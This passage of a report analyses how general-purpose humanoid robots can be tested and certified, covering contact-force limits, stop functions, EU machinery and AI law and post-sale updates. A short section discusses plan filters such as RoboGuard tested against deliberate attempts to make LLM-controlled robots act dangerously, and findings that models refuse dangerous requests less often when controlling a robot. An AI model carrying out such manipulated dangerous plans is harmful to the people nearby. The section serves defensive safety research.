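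Recalculating doesn't work for tasks that never came up in the test. In the earlier example of trial homes, about 12% of future requests were of a kind the company had never seen. If the robot fails at 0.195% of the familiar requests and nobody knows how it does on the rest, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.17% to 12.2%. The unfamiliar requests account for nearly all of that range, so more testing on familiar ones would hardly narrow it.

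Testers can cover unknown conditions when those conditions vary along a scale with known ends, as sensor standards show. Laser scanners that detect people have to work whatever those people are wearing. The study of robots in public places by Memmesheimer and colleagues describes one such test, which uses cylinders and cones to represent body parts. Testers cover them in black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers, then in white material that reflects 80% to 90%, and then in material that reflects the light straight back to the scanner. If the scanner detects all of these, it will probably detect a grey skirt, because the skirt's brightness lies between the extremes tested. The company can test payload, lighting and floor slope in the same way. But household tasks don't lie on a scale, so success at the two hardest tasks the company can think of doesn't imply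 success at the others.

### Results from unfamiliar rooms

The remaining option is to test robots in places they haven't seen and count how often they succeed, as Figure did in 30 homes. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the company reported in September 2026 that its robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), all in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The 420 trials were not fully independent, because each home supplied 14 on average, and a slippery floor or a dark kitchen affects every trial in that home. The uncertainty about the next home is therefore larger than the margin of error for 420 independent trials, which would be about five percentage points either way. It is larger still for a home in a different country, with different cupboards and smaller rooms. Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports that nobody has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations.

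The result is more informative than most because it includes the number of attempts. In November 2026 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes a humanoid that competes with Figure's, said that most demonstrations of humanoids were staged, and gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple after someone moved the table. Five days later Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, posted a 41-second clip in which a Figure 03 picked up an apple and found it again after a person moved the table. Adcock called it "zero shot and fully autonomous", meaning that the robot had no specific training for the task and no human operator. The clip shows that the robot can do this, but viewers don't know how many attempts the company filmed. Even if it filmed only one, a single success is statistically compatible with a robot that fails 95% of the time. Google DeepMind's demonstrations of Gemini Robotics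 1.5 with unfamiliar objects have the same limitation.

Unfamiliar instructions have received less of this kind of testing. Sun and colleagues, for instance, did not vary the wording of their dangerous requests. They did find that the models they tested refused far less often on a real robot than in text, although the danger was the same. A good result in one condition therefore does not guarantee a good result in another, just as benchmark scores can fail to predict how an AI model performs in use.

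Memmesheimer and colleagues took a slower approach with their three robots, two for cleaning and one for helping library visitors. From 2023 to 2025, a panel of specialists evaluated each robot twice on site, in increasingly realistic conditions, and revised its measures as it went. As the conditions became more realistic, more problems appeared that uniform measures only partly captured. The panel did not produce a score for comparing the robots directly, and it concluded that the procedure for choosing measures is what carries over from one use to another. This is discouraging for a general-purpose robot, because the panel needed different measures for each of the three robots even though each had only one job.

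None of these results comes near the rates that performance levels require. The 56% completion rate measures usefulness, and most failures in the other 44% may have been harmless, for instance if the robot stopped. To measure danger, the company has to record harmful events separately from unfinished tasks, and it should count them by home as well as by trial. Even if a robot worked in 30 homes without a dangerous event, up to about 10% of similar homes could still have one over the same period of use.

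## Protective measures that work whatever the task

A company that cannot list or test all of its robot's tasks can still limit the harm when something goes wrong. The law ranks design first, then guards and protective devices, then information. For a general-purpose robot, the most valuable measures at each stage are those that don't depend on knowing the task. A padded elbow, for example, protects a child whatever the robot is carrying.

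### Lower mass, soft covering and limited speed

Designers of robot arms that work beside people use limits on how hard a robot may press or strike each part of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits mainly to a project at the University of Mainz, which measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain from slow pressure at 29 places on the body. Because pain starts before injury, the limits leave a margin. ISO published them in 2016 and moved them unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025. For lasting contact, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest or hand and 65 newtons on the face, according to *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). For impacts shorter than half a second, ISO generally allows at least twice as much, because tissue tolerates brief loads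 better.

To turn a force into a speed limit, the assessor treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. The spring is most compressed, and the force greatest, when both masses are moving at the same speed. By then the tissue has absorbed part of the robot's kinetic energy. Setting that energy equal to the most the tissue can absorb without pain gives:

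v = F × √((1/m₁ + 1/m₂) ÷ k)

F is the permitted force, m₁ the moving mass of the robot, m₂ the mass of the body part and k the stiffness of the tissue. The table applies this to the 66 kg humanoid, using ISO's values for adults.

| Contact | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| The robot walks into the chest of someone who can move back | 0.35 m/s |
| The same, but the person has their back to a wall | 0.11 m/s |
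| The robot's body hits someone's face | 0.12 m/s |
| Only an arm, with a moving mass of 2 kg, hits someone's face | 0.20 m/s |

The illustrative home envelope allowed 0.25 m/s near people, which is acceptable only in the first case. The warehouse envelope allowed 0.5 m/s, which is too fast in all four cases.

Padding as soft as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the first limit from 0.35 to 0.5 m/s. It would have to be more than 11 mm thick, because a force of 280 newtons would compress it by that much. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) makes a similar correction for soft coverings on two industrial arms and compares the results with measured impacts.

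Reducing a robot's mass helps less in a walking collision than in a fall. A 30 kg robot's speed limit for walking into someone's chest would be 0.43 m/s, but its limit for the face would still be 0.12 m/s, because a head is so much lighter than either robot. In a fall, a 30 kg robot would release less than half as much energy as the heavier robot, assuming the same height and build.

The company could also fit motors too weak to hurt anyone, but the warehouse robot needs stronger ones. To lift a 15 kg box, its arms together must push up with about 147 newtons, which already exceeds the limit for lasting contact with a chest. The robot therefore needs a control system that limits its force, and that system can fail. Weak motors are more realistic for the home envelope, where the payload is 5 kg.

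None of these calculations uses the task as an input, but they do depend on who is nearby. The numbers in Annex M come from healthy adult volunteers in Mainz, so the company can use the formula for a toddler but not those numbers. ISO 10218-2 also excludes domestic settings.

### Why the limits don't cover a knife or a cup of tea

The contact limits assume that the robot touches people with something blunt. The data behind them do not cover edged or pointed objects, as Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*. They swung a weighted pendulum fitted with an aluminium edge, thin sheet or wedge at pigs' front feet, as a substitute for human hands, in 1,080 glancing collisions. They observed no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 joules with the edge, 1.10 joules with the sheet and 2.68 joules with the wedge.

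An arm with a moving mass of 2 kg has 1 joule of energy at 1 m/s. At that speed it could cut someone with the edge but probably not with the wedge, so whether the movement is safe depends on what the robot is holding. Head-on blows cut at less than half the energy. The thresholds are also uncertain at the low end, because a few cuts occurred at the gentlest settings tested and a kitchen knife is made to be sharper than any of the shapes used.

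A slow push can also be dangerous, because the harm depends on pressure. If the robot presses with 10 newtons, a fourteenth of the limit for a hand, through a knife tip of one square millimetre, the pressure is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. Zanella and colleagues associate pressures above that level with a needle.

Hartmann and colleagues report that, for heat, ISO 10218-2:2025 refers to a separate standard on hot and cold surfaces. That standard covers a hot motor housing, but a robot can also scald someone by spilling tea, with almost no force and no dangerous surface of its own.

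ISO's committee partly acknowledged this problem when it stopped using the term "collaborative robot". According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition treats collaboration as a property of the application, which includes the objects the robot handles. The integrator of an arm that packs soft toys can therefore show that contact is safe, but the maker of the humanoid can show this only for the robot with empty hands.

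### Safety functions outside the learned controller

The next group of measures is meant to prevent contact. The company can't verify everything the humanoid's vision-language-action model might do, but it can add a small separate computer that monitors a few quantities, such as speed and distance, and overrides the model when one of them passes a limit. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a computer of this kind in the two-legged robot Digit. The computer intervenes if the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. Its program is short and doesn't change when the company retrains the model, so engineers can verify it once and keep relying on it.

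One such function slows or stops the robot when someone comes too close. The robot has to stop before the person can reach it, so the required distance includes how far both travel while the robot reacts and brakes. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 0.5 m/s, and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then another 1 second to stop. The person covers 1.92 m in that time and the robot 0.35 m, so the required distance is about 2.3 m before any allowance for measurement errors. ISO made the full formula binding in the 2025 edition.

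Distance monitoring, which stops the robot when a person comes too close, works for any task the robot can do alone. That covers most warehouse work but much less of what people want at home. A warehouse aisle has room for the required distance, but in a kitchen 3 m wide the robot would stop whenever anyone came in. It could also never hand anyone a cup, because that requires getting close.

The company can also divide the building into zones. The separate computer compares the robot's position with a map and keeps it away from the stairs or out of the nursery. Zones don't depend on the task either, but someone has to draw them and update them when the nursery moves to another room.

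Distance monitoring depends on the robot first detecting the person. A laser scanner can do this by treating everything nearby as a possible person, but then a robot in a cluttered home would hardly move. Telling a child from a chair usually takes a learned model, so even a simple function for deciding when to stop then relies on a complex component. NVIDIA reports that Agility is building NVIDIA's AI hardware and software into Digit's system for detecting people.

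### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The usual response to a serious fault is to cut the power. This makes the fenced palletizing arm harmless because brakes hold it in place, but the humanoid would fall, since only its motors keep it balanced. An emergency stop could therefore drop the 66 kg robot on the person who pressed the button.

Engineers distinguish a category 0 stop, which removes power at once, from a category 1 stop, which first brings the machine to rest under control. Agility Robotics says the third generation of its humanoid robot Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if communication failed. It later moved the safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which also works when the connection is lost. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*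 explains that the motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling over. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the onboard safety computer's functions reach performance level d, one below the highest.

Even so, Agility kept every deployed Digit behind barriers. On 15 September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Tangermann describes a promotional video in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. It can also step aside or stand still, depending on the kind of human presence it detects. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

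Kneeling is a good response to the balance problem because it makes a later loss of power less dangerous. If kneeling lowered the 66 kg humanoid's centre of mass from 0.8 m to 0.4 m, a fall would release about 260 joules instead of 520. The robot ends up in the same low, stable position whatever it was doing beforehand.

Kneeling takes time, though. If the humanoid needed 3 seconds, the person in the earlier calculation would have to be about 5.5 m away when it began. Kneeling also requires working legs, sensors and a charged battery, so it won't work for every fault that makes a robot fall. In a home, the robot might kneel on a toddler who is holding its leg, or tip hot tea over itself and anyone nearby, so the risk again depends partly on what it is carrying.

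Agility does not present Digit 5 as ready for homes. The robot will share a space with workers at a safe distance, and the company expects to need much more evidence before it can work among the public. Claims Journal reports that the company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. Those hours come from earlier models working behind barriers. Even if none of them had included a dangerous failure, they would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of such failures was below about 5 per 100,000 hours, which is within the range of level a, the lowest.

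Agility and FORT Robotics, a safety company, also plan protection from outside the robot, with a handheld stop control and systems that let Digit detect people beyond the range of its own sensors (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). A warehouse can pay for sensors at blind corners and a supervisor who carries the control, but few families will want either.

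ISO's unfinished standard for balancing robots may not prescribe how they should stop. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the work, the group writing the standard wants to define safe outcomes and let each maker choose how to achieve them. The group began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline.

### Written rules, plan filters and refusals

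A speed monitor can't detect whether the robot is handling tea or bleach. To deal with such dangers, the company needs safeguards that can interpret what the robot sees and hears. The simplest is a set of written rules that the model receives along with each instruction, such as "never give a small object to a baby". The company can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a plan filter, a separate program that checks each plan before the robot carries it out.

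*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a plan filter that combines a language model with conventional checking. Its designers write general safety rules in advance. A language model, separate from the one that plans the robot's work, uses a description of the surroundings to turn those rules into specific constraints. For example, a rule against blocking emergency exits might become a ban on parking at one door. The constraints are written in a formal logic, so an ordinary algorithm can check the plan against them and, if necessary, find a safe plan that stays close to what the user asked for.

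The researchers tested RoboGuard against deliberate attempts to make robots behave dangerously, in simulation and in the real world. It cut the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans. The last result matters because a filter could get a perfect safety score by blocking everything. In a home that makes 50 safe requests a day, a filter that wrongly blocked 2% of them would block one every day, and the family would soon want to switch it off.

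A separate filter is probably more dependable than the model's own refusals. Sun and colleagues found that models refuse much less often when controlling a robot than when responding in text. But RoboGuard's algorithm can check only the constraints it receives. If the language model overlooks a danger, or the description of the room leaves out a baby, a dangerous plan can still pass. The method also needs a plan made of recognisable steps, whereas a vision-language-action model may turn "tidy the bathroom" directly into movements.

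The remaining 2.5% is still high by machinery standards. In the earlier example, 1,000 homes made about 250 hazardous requests of a new kind each day. A filter that missed 2.5% of them would let through about six a day, or one every 2,600 hours of robot operation. Even performance level a allows at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. The comparison is rough, since families rarely try to trick their robot and many unsafe plans would injure nobody, but it shows that a filter can do very well in a test and still fall far short of a performance level.

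### Warnings for people without training

Warnings and training come last in the legal order, and they depend on the task more than any other measure does. The humanoid's manual can warn against standing below the robot on the stairs, but not against a combination of objects that nobody at the company thought of.

Instructions also depend on the user. At home, the buyer may read the manual, but a babysitter won't and a toddler can't. Longer manuals don't solve this. In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the section on the instruction handbook grew from 10 subsections to 23, by Hartmann and colleagues' count. The section now requires data on contact areas and effective masses, which help a safety engineer but not someone using the machine at home.

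Warnings from the robot itself work better because they come at the right moment. A tone before the robot moves helps with any task and requires no reading. A specific warning such as "This cup is hot" is more useful still, but the robot can give it only after recognising the danger, so specific warnings have the same weakness as a plan filter. People also stop listening to a robot that warns them many times a day.

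### Whether a learned safeguard can support a safety claim

Engineers disagree about how much of this protection a company may count when it claims a robot is safe. Some would count only simple functions that someone can verify separately. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who heads the Italian humanoid maker, contrasts a machine that is "clever on average" with one that is "safe in the worst case". The company's robot has safety-critical controls that are independent of its AI, and a skin that senses force, proximity and temperature.

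The main argument for this position is that an engineer can work out how a speed monitor behaves at every possible speed, but nobody can list every scene that a learned model might misread. Testing can't easily make up for this, because it would take so many hours without a failure.

Others reply that simple functions miss the dangers that make a general-purpose robot different from other machines. Suppose someone has poured bleach into a cup to soak a stain, and a child asks the robot for a drink. The robot could keep its balance, bring the cup slowly and release it gently, with every monitored quantity inside its limits. Adding more checks would not solve this, since nobody can list all such dangers in advance. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, calls AI-driven safety "the key".

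In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit makes the related argument that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, an earlier decision has already gone wrong. iMerit also has a commercial interest, but the argument fits the bleach example, where the mistake was choosing that cup.

The two positions are easier to compare on specific dangers, so the table shows what each layer could do about those posed by the 66 kg humanoid in a home.

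| Danger | Design | Separate safety functions | Learned safeguards | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot walks into a grandmother | Padding and low speed soften the impact | Distance monitoring can prevent it | Could choose a route around her | A tone helps if she hears it |
| It falls beside a toddler | Lower mass helps, but the fall may still kill | Kneeling helps if there is time and the legs still work | Could keep it away from the child, but not stop a fall | No use to the toddler |
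| It hands hot tea to someone holding a baby | No effect | A temperature sensor in the hand might block it | May recognise both the tea and the baby | Helps if the adult has a free hand |
| It serves a cup of bleach | No effect | No effect | May infer the danger from a bottle nearby | Parents can lock bleach away, if they remember |

The simple functions work best against the hazards in the first two rows, which come from the robot's own movement. The company should base its safety claim for those hazards on the simple functions, and a learned model shouldn't be able to switch them off. They don't help in the last row, where even the learned safeguard may fail because bleach in a cup can look like water.

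Hot tea lies in between, since the company can measure part of the danger. The robot doesn't need to understand what tea is to follow a rule that its hand must release nothing above 50 °C while a person is within reach. The rule wouldn't cover tea in a well-insulated mug, but an engineer can verify the rule and state that exception. Where such a measurement exists, it is a better basis for a claim than the model's judgement.

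Agility Robotics proposes a way to make learned components more acceptable when no simple substitute exists. The maker would measure how often the model fails and under what conditions, detect failures as they happen, and keep monitoring the robots after sale for unanticipated situations. This is reasonable for detecting people, because testers can count how often a robot misses a person under defined conditions. It is harder for hazards like bleach in a cup, because the next hazard of that kind may involve different objects.

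The company should therefore still use a plan filter in the home, since it will prevent some injuries that nothing else would. But it should report the filter's results as test results, along with the test conditions and the false refusals, and should not use them to justify a weaker stop function or a wider envelope. For household chemicals, the most reliable measure is still a locked cupboard, which the company has to rely on the family to lock.

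## Who assesses a new use after the robot is sold

The company chose padding, speed limits and stop functions for the uses it had assessed before selling the 66 kg humanoid. Once the robot is at work, users will think of other tasks, and someone should check whether those measures still suit the new tasks. For ordinary robot arms, the integrator is responsible for this check.

### From a bare arm to a finished cell

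Makers usually supply a robot arm without a gripper, a fence or an assigned task, so EU law treats it as partly completed machinery. ISO 10218-1 is the standard for the arm's maker and ISO 10218-2 is for the integrator. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds coverage of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the maker can no longer leave that to the integrator.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation specifies the documents that connect the two assessments:

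1. The arm's maker assesses the arm and keeps a technical file for the authorities for at least ten years. The file describes what the arm is meant to do once it is part of a machine.
2. The maker gives the integrator assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. The declaration lists the legal requirements that the arm already meets. It also forbids anyone to put the arm into service before the finished machine has its own declaration of conformity.
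3. The integrator assesses the whole cell, deals with the requirements that the arm's maker couldn't meet alone, and adds both documents to its own file.
4. The integrator signs the declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and gives the warehouse the instructions for use.

In the box-stacking cell, the arm's maker could declare that the stop function was reliable, but not that boxes would stay inside the fence, because it didn't know the arm would handle boxes. The integrator had to deal with that risk. The use can be unknown when the arm leaves the factory, as long as a trained person writes it down before the arm starts work. A warehouse that buys a bare arm and builds the cell itself takes on the integrator's job, since the Regulation counts anyone who makes a machine for their own use as its manufacturer.

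### A spoken task with no integrator

The humanoid works straight out of the box. Suppose a warehouse worker tells it to carry a leaking drum of solvent out to the yard. The worker has now chosen the object, the route and the people the robot will pass, which is much of what an integrator records as the limits of an application. But the worker has no declaration of incorporation to read, no training in risk assessment and no reason to think anyone needs to assess the task. The same is true of a father who asks the robot to steady a ladder while he changes a light bulb.

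Under the Machinery Regulation, asking a robot to do a new task creates no duty to assess that task, because talking to a robot is using it, not modifying it. The company should already have assessed the task if the instructions allow it or if people will predictably ask for it anyway, but any other task goes unassessed.

The company could bring the integrator back by selling the humanoid only as partly completed machinery. An integrator would then map the aisles, choose the objects the robot handles and add scanners for each warehouse. This would work, but the robot would then have a fixed application, which might remove the reason for buying a humanoid. It wouldn't work in homes, because few families would pay an engineer to visit before they used the robot for something new.

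### Who could check new tasks instead

Employers already have part of the duty to assess new uses. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, they must assess the risks to their workers, including risks from the equipment they choose. A 2009 directive requires them to provide equipment that suits the work. An employer who wants a warehouse humanoid to carry solvent must therefore assess that task, even though the robot hasn't changed. Labour inspectors can enforce this.

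An employer can assess only the tasks it knows about, and a worker on the night shift might give the robot a new task without asking first. The manufacturer can help by building the robot to accept new kinds of task only from trained supervisors. The Regulation allows controls that restrict some functions to certain categories of operator.

The framework directive doesn't cover most homes, because they have no employer. It also excludes domestic servants, so it doesn't cover a family that employs a cleaner. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a brochure from the Dutch technology industry's employers' association, sets out what manufacturers, employers and owners must do when someone modifies a machine. It similarly excludes consumers' do-it-yourself machinery, for which it only recommends good practice.

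Approval by the maker could work in both places. The maker would test each new skill, and the robot would run only skills with the maker's digital signature. If the maker approved something dangerous, the authorities could make it correct or recall the robots. However, one skill can have many uses. A maker that has approved "pour from a bottle" doesn't know whether the bottle will hold juice or drain cleaner, so each approval needs its own operating envelope. A maker that sells skills also has a commercial reason to approve them quickly.

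A locked set of tasks uses the same kind of software, but the company fixes the list before the sale. This keeps the robot closest to its original assessment but limits its usefulness the most. The lock also depends on the robot interpreting requests correctly, since "put this away" may be permitted when "this" is a plate but not when it is a bottle of bleach.

An outside body has no sales to lose, but it would be far too slow to check every new task users think of. It could instead check how the company approves skills. The Regulation already has a procedure like this, called full quality assurance, in which an independent body approves a manufacturer's system for design and testing and then monitors it.

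| Remedy | Who can enforce it in a warehouse | Who can enforce it in a home | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker approves each skill | The maker, through software; authorities, against the maker | The same | Approved skills used on dangerous objects |
| Employer assesses each task | Labour inspectors | Usually nobody | Tasks that workers don't report |
| Maker locks the set of tasks | The maker and the site's supervisors | The maker, unless the owner breaks the lock | Dangerous objects within a permitted task |
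| Outside body checks | Authorities, where the law requires a check | Authorities, through the maker | Whatever users invent between checks |

In a warehouse, it is probably best for the employer to assess each new task and for the task to stay locked until a supervisor allows it, because the employer knows the site and has a legal duty to look after the people there. In a home, only the company can do much in advance. It should approve skills with conditions attached, and the robot should enforce the conditions it can measure.

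### When EU law requires a fresh assessment

The Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
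- The hazard or risk calls for new guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or for further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Belingard and Boy's (2023) line-by-line comparison in *Machinery* shows that the 2006 Directive had no such definition. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, manufacturers, integrators, national bodies and outside experts had to judge for themselves which changes required a new CE marking.

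The new definition is clearer but narrow, and a change that brings a serious new hazard into a home can fall outside it. Suppose a downloaded skill teaches the humanoid to chop vegetables, which adds the hazard of a knife. If a written rule to keep the knife away from people were judged to be enough, the skill would need no new protective device and no extra stability, so it would not be a substantial modification.

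Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. They must assess it, prepare the technical file and declare on their sole responsibility that it meets the law. If the machine is part of a larger installation and the change affects only that machine, the duties cover only that machine. The Regulation exempts non-professional users who modify their own machine for their own use. It is stricter with importers and distributors, who are treated as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that "might" affect its compliance. A shop that loads extra skills onto humanoids before selling them could easily count as a manufacturer under this rule.

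### Three updates

Suppose a warehouse finds its humanoid too slow and installs software from another firm that raises its speed near people from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. If the robot still brakes at the same rate, it now takes 3 seconds to stop after reacting, instead of 1. While it reacts and brakes, a person walking towards it covers 5.1 m and the robot covers 2.6 m, so the required distance grows from about 2.3 m to 7.7 m. The robot can't see that far around a corner, so the warehouse has to install scanners at the ends of the aisles and connect them to the robot's stop function. This is a substantial modification because the maker didn't plan it, it increases an existing risk, and it needs new protective devices that change the safety control system. The warehouse therefore becomes the manufacturer of a humanoid, which its managers may not have expected. A well-designed robot would have blocked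 the change, because the Regulation requires control systems to prevent operators from altering settings where this could be dangerous.

A security patch from the robot's maker is clearly outside the definition if it fixes a vulnerability in the wireless connection and does not change the robot's movements, because the maker planned it and it creates no hazard.

The disputed case is a cooking skill that the maker sends to robots already in homes. The sales page promised "new skills every month", but the original assessment didn't cover hot oil. The maker could argue that it had planned the update, so the skill falls outside the definition of a substantial modification. Under that reading, any manufacturer could avoid the rule by advertising future updates. The reading also fits badly with the Regulation's definition of a machine's lifetime, which includes digital changes the manufacturer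 foresaw. Since protective measures must aim to eliminate risk throughout the foreseeable lifetime, a manufacturer that foresees a change should also assess it.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, treats a software update as a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee "in the initial risk assessment", according to Prighter's *Recital 39*. The Machinery Regulation doesn't include that phrase, but it would make sense to read its "foreseen" the same way.

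Even on that reading, the cooking skill has to meet the last condition. The maker might add a rule that stops the hand from releasing anything hot near a person. If the hand already has a temperature sensor, the rule is only software, and whether software alone counts as a new protective device is unclear. The Regulation lists software as an example of a safety component, which suggests that it could. The official guide might settle this, but the chapters that IBF Solutions listed as published by 11 November 2026 don't cover substantial modification.

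The dispute matters less for robots the maker has yet to sell. Their design now includes the cooking skill, so the maker has to assess it whether or not the update was a substantial modification. The dispute matters more for robots already in homes, and most of all when another firm wrote the skill. When a householder taps "install", either the householder or the firm could be seen as carrying out the modification. If it is the householder, the exemption applies, and thousands of homes could be running a dangerous skill for which nobody has taken on the manufacturer's duties. Holding the firm responsible is more sensible, but the Regulation doesn't specify who carries out a modification when it is downloaded.

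A retrained model is harder to classify than a skill, because it may slightly change how the robot does everything. After an update, the robot might grip cups better but pass closer to people. The maker can't check every changed movement, but it can repeat the tests it ran before the sale and compare the failure rate for each kind of task. If any rate has risen, the maker should treat the update as a new risk, whatever its legal status.

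### What the records would reveal

Unforeseen uses might also come to light afterwards, through the robot's records. The Regulation requires the machine to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence when anyone changes its software or settings. Two further requirements concern how long records must last:

- A log must trace interventions and the versions of safety software that anyone uploads after the sale. It must cover five years from each upload.
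- If the machine's behaviour is at least partly self-evolving, it must also be able to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems. The data must last for one year.

Suppose the robot serves a child a cup of bleach. The five-year log would show which safety software was installed that day, and the one-year record might show that the speed monitor detected a person and correctly slowed the robot down. If no safety function checked what was in the cup, the bleach might not appear in either record. The records are good evidence of whether a known safety function worked or someone tampered with it, but poor evidence of what people use the robot for, because an unforeseen use is likely to involve a hazard that no safety function monitors.

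The Regulation also requires these records "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. A company that wants to learn about new uses therefore needs a separate log of requests, objects and rooms, and a legal basis for collecting it. Such a log would reveal much about a family's private life. The company could reduce the intrusion by having the robot classify each request and send back only the number of each kind. Those counts would be enough to estimate how often new kinds occur, but not to investigate an accident.

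Stronger duties may come with the requirements for high-risk AI that the Commission must add by August 2028. Under the amendment, quoted in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, these requirements must reflect several articles of the AI Act, including those on automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. A company monitoring its robots under such rules would be much more likely to discover an unexpected use. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

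What gets monitored will also depend on which AI systems count as high-risk. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an AI system has a safety function under the AI Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation or convenience don't qualify. The humanoid's maker could argue that the robot's person detector is for safety and that the model choosing which cup to pick up is for convenience. The monitoring might then leave out the cup-choosing model, which caused the accident.

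### When a third party must assess the machine

Most manufacturers in the EU assess their own machines and sign the declaration themselves. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions. Machines in Part A always need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. Machines in Part B, such as many circular saws, need one only if the manufacturer hasn't fully applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

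Neither part lists humanoids, but Part A includes machinery with built-in systems that use machine learning, have at least partly self-evolving behaviour and carry out safety functions. A humanoid that uses a learned model to detect people might qualify, but the meaning of "self-evolving" is unsettled. Even then, notified bodies would assess only those built-in systems, as they agreed in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). They would examine the person detector, but not the legs or the robot's decision to hand someone a knife.

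The same guidance says notified bodies don't have to check whether the emissions data in sales literature matches the manual, because sales literature isn't part of the technical file. By that reasoning, a body could approve the person detector without watching the video of the robot handing a boy his breakfast.

Third-party assessment gives more control over updates. After a notified body has examined a design, the manufacturer must tell it about every change that may affect compliance, and such changes need additional approval. This includes planned changes, such as monthly updates promised in advance. The certificate lasts at most five years. A manufacturer that retrained its person detector every month could need up to 60 additional approvals in that time, which might persuade it to retrain less often or to keep the detector separate from the rest of the software.

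The Commission could also put general-purpose robots as a whole in Part A. The permitted grounds include uncertain risk assessment methods and a lack of suitable harmonised standards. But the Commission must first find that the risk is serious. The evidence it must consider includes accident data for at least the preceding four years, and new kinds of machine don't have such data.

Evidence about home robots may stay limited even after accidents occur. In April 2026 the European Commission told its machinery experts that the data behind its study of high-risk machines came mainly from workplaces. It had tried to include other accidents from the European Injury Database, but the data structures were incompatible. The Regulation lets the Commission consider any other relevant information, which could include a maker's impact tests or near misses. If any member state raises a concern about a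 type of machine, the Commission must carry out its assessment immediately.

Listing the humanoid in Part A would bring in a notified body with no stake in the robot's sales. The body could challenge vague limits and weak tests, but it still wouldn't know what families will ask the robot to do. It would examine a sample robot and the maker's documents, so its check would be only as informative as the limits written in those documents.

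### The United States

American practice relies more on employers and on action after something goes wrong. The United States adopted the previous edition of ISO 10218 as a national standard, ANSI R15.06, and in February 2025 work was under way to adopt the new one, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The division of responsibility between robot makers and integrators is therefore much the same. But the United States has no CE marking, and the federal workplace regulator, OSHA, doesn't approve robots before sale. OSHA can penalise an employer who fails to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, so an American warehouse would also have good reason to assess the solvent task.

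For robots used in American homes, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall, and companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Injured people can also sue. These measures give companies a reason to think about new uses, but they usually take effect only after someone has discovered the danger.

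## How general-purpose AI models are assessed

Chatbot developers faced this problem before the makers of humanoids did. A developer can't list everything people will type into a chatbot, and other firms build the underlying model into products that the developer may never hear about. Like machinery law, the European Union's AI Act started from the idea that the rules should depend on what a product is for. Legislators then had to add a second approach for models with no specific purpose.

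### How general-purpose models came into the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, modeling it on EU product safety law. The proposal sorted AI systems by their uses. It banned a few, set strict requirements for high-risk ones such as those used to choose between job applicants, required companies to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, and added no requirements for most others. A company had to know its system's purpose before it could tell which rules applied.

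The final Act of 2024 still works this way for AI systems. *Article 3*, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". This covers what the provider states in its instructions, technical documentation and, unlike in machinery law, "promotional or sales materials and statements". If a company's terms forbid customers to rank job applicants with its chatbot but its sales page shows a manager doing so, the company could hardly deny that ranking applicants is an intended purpose.

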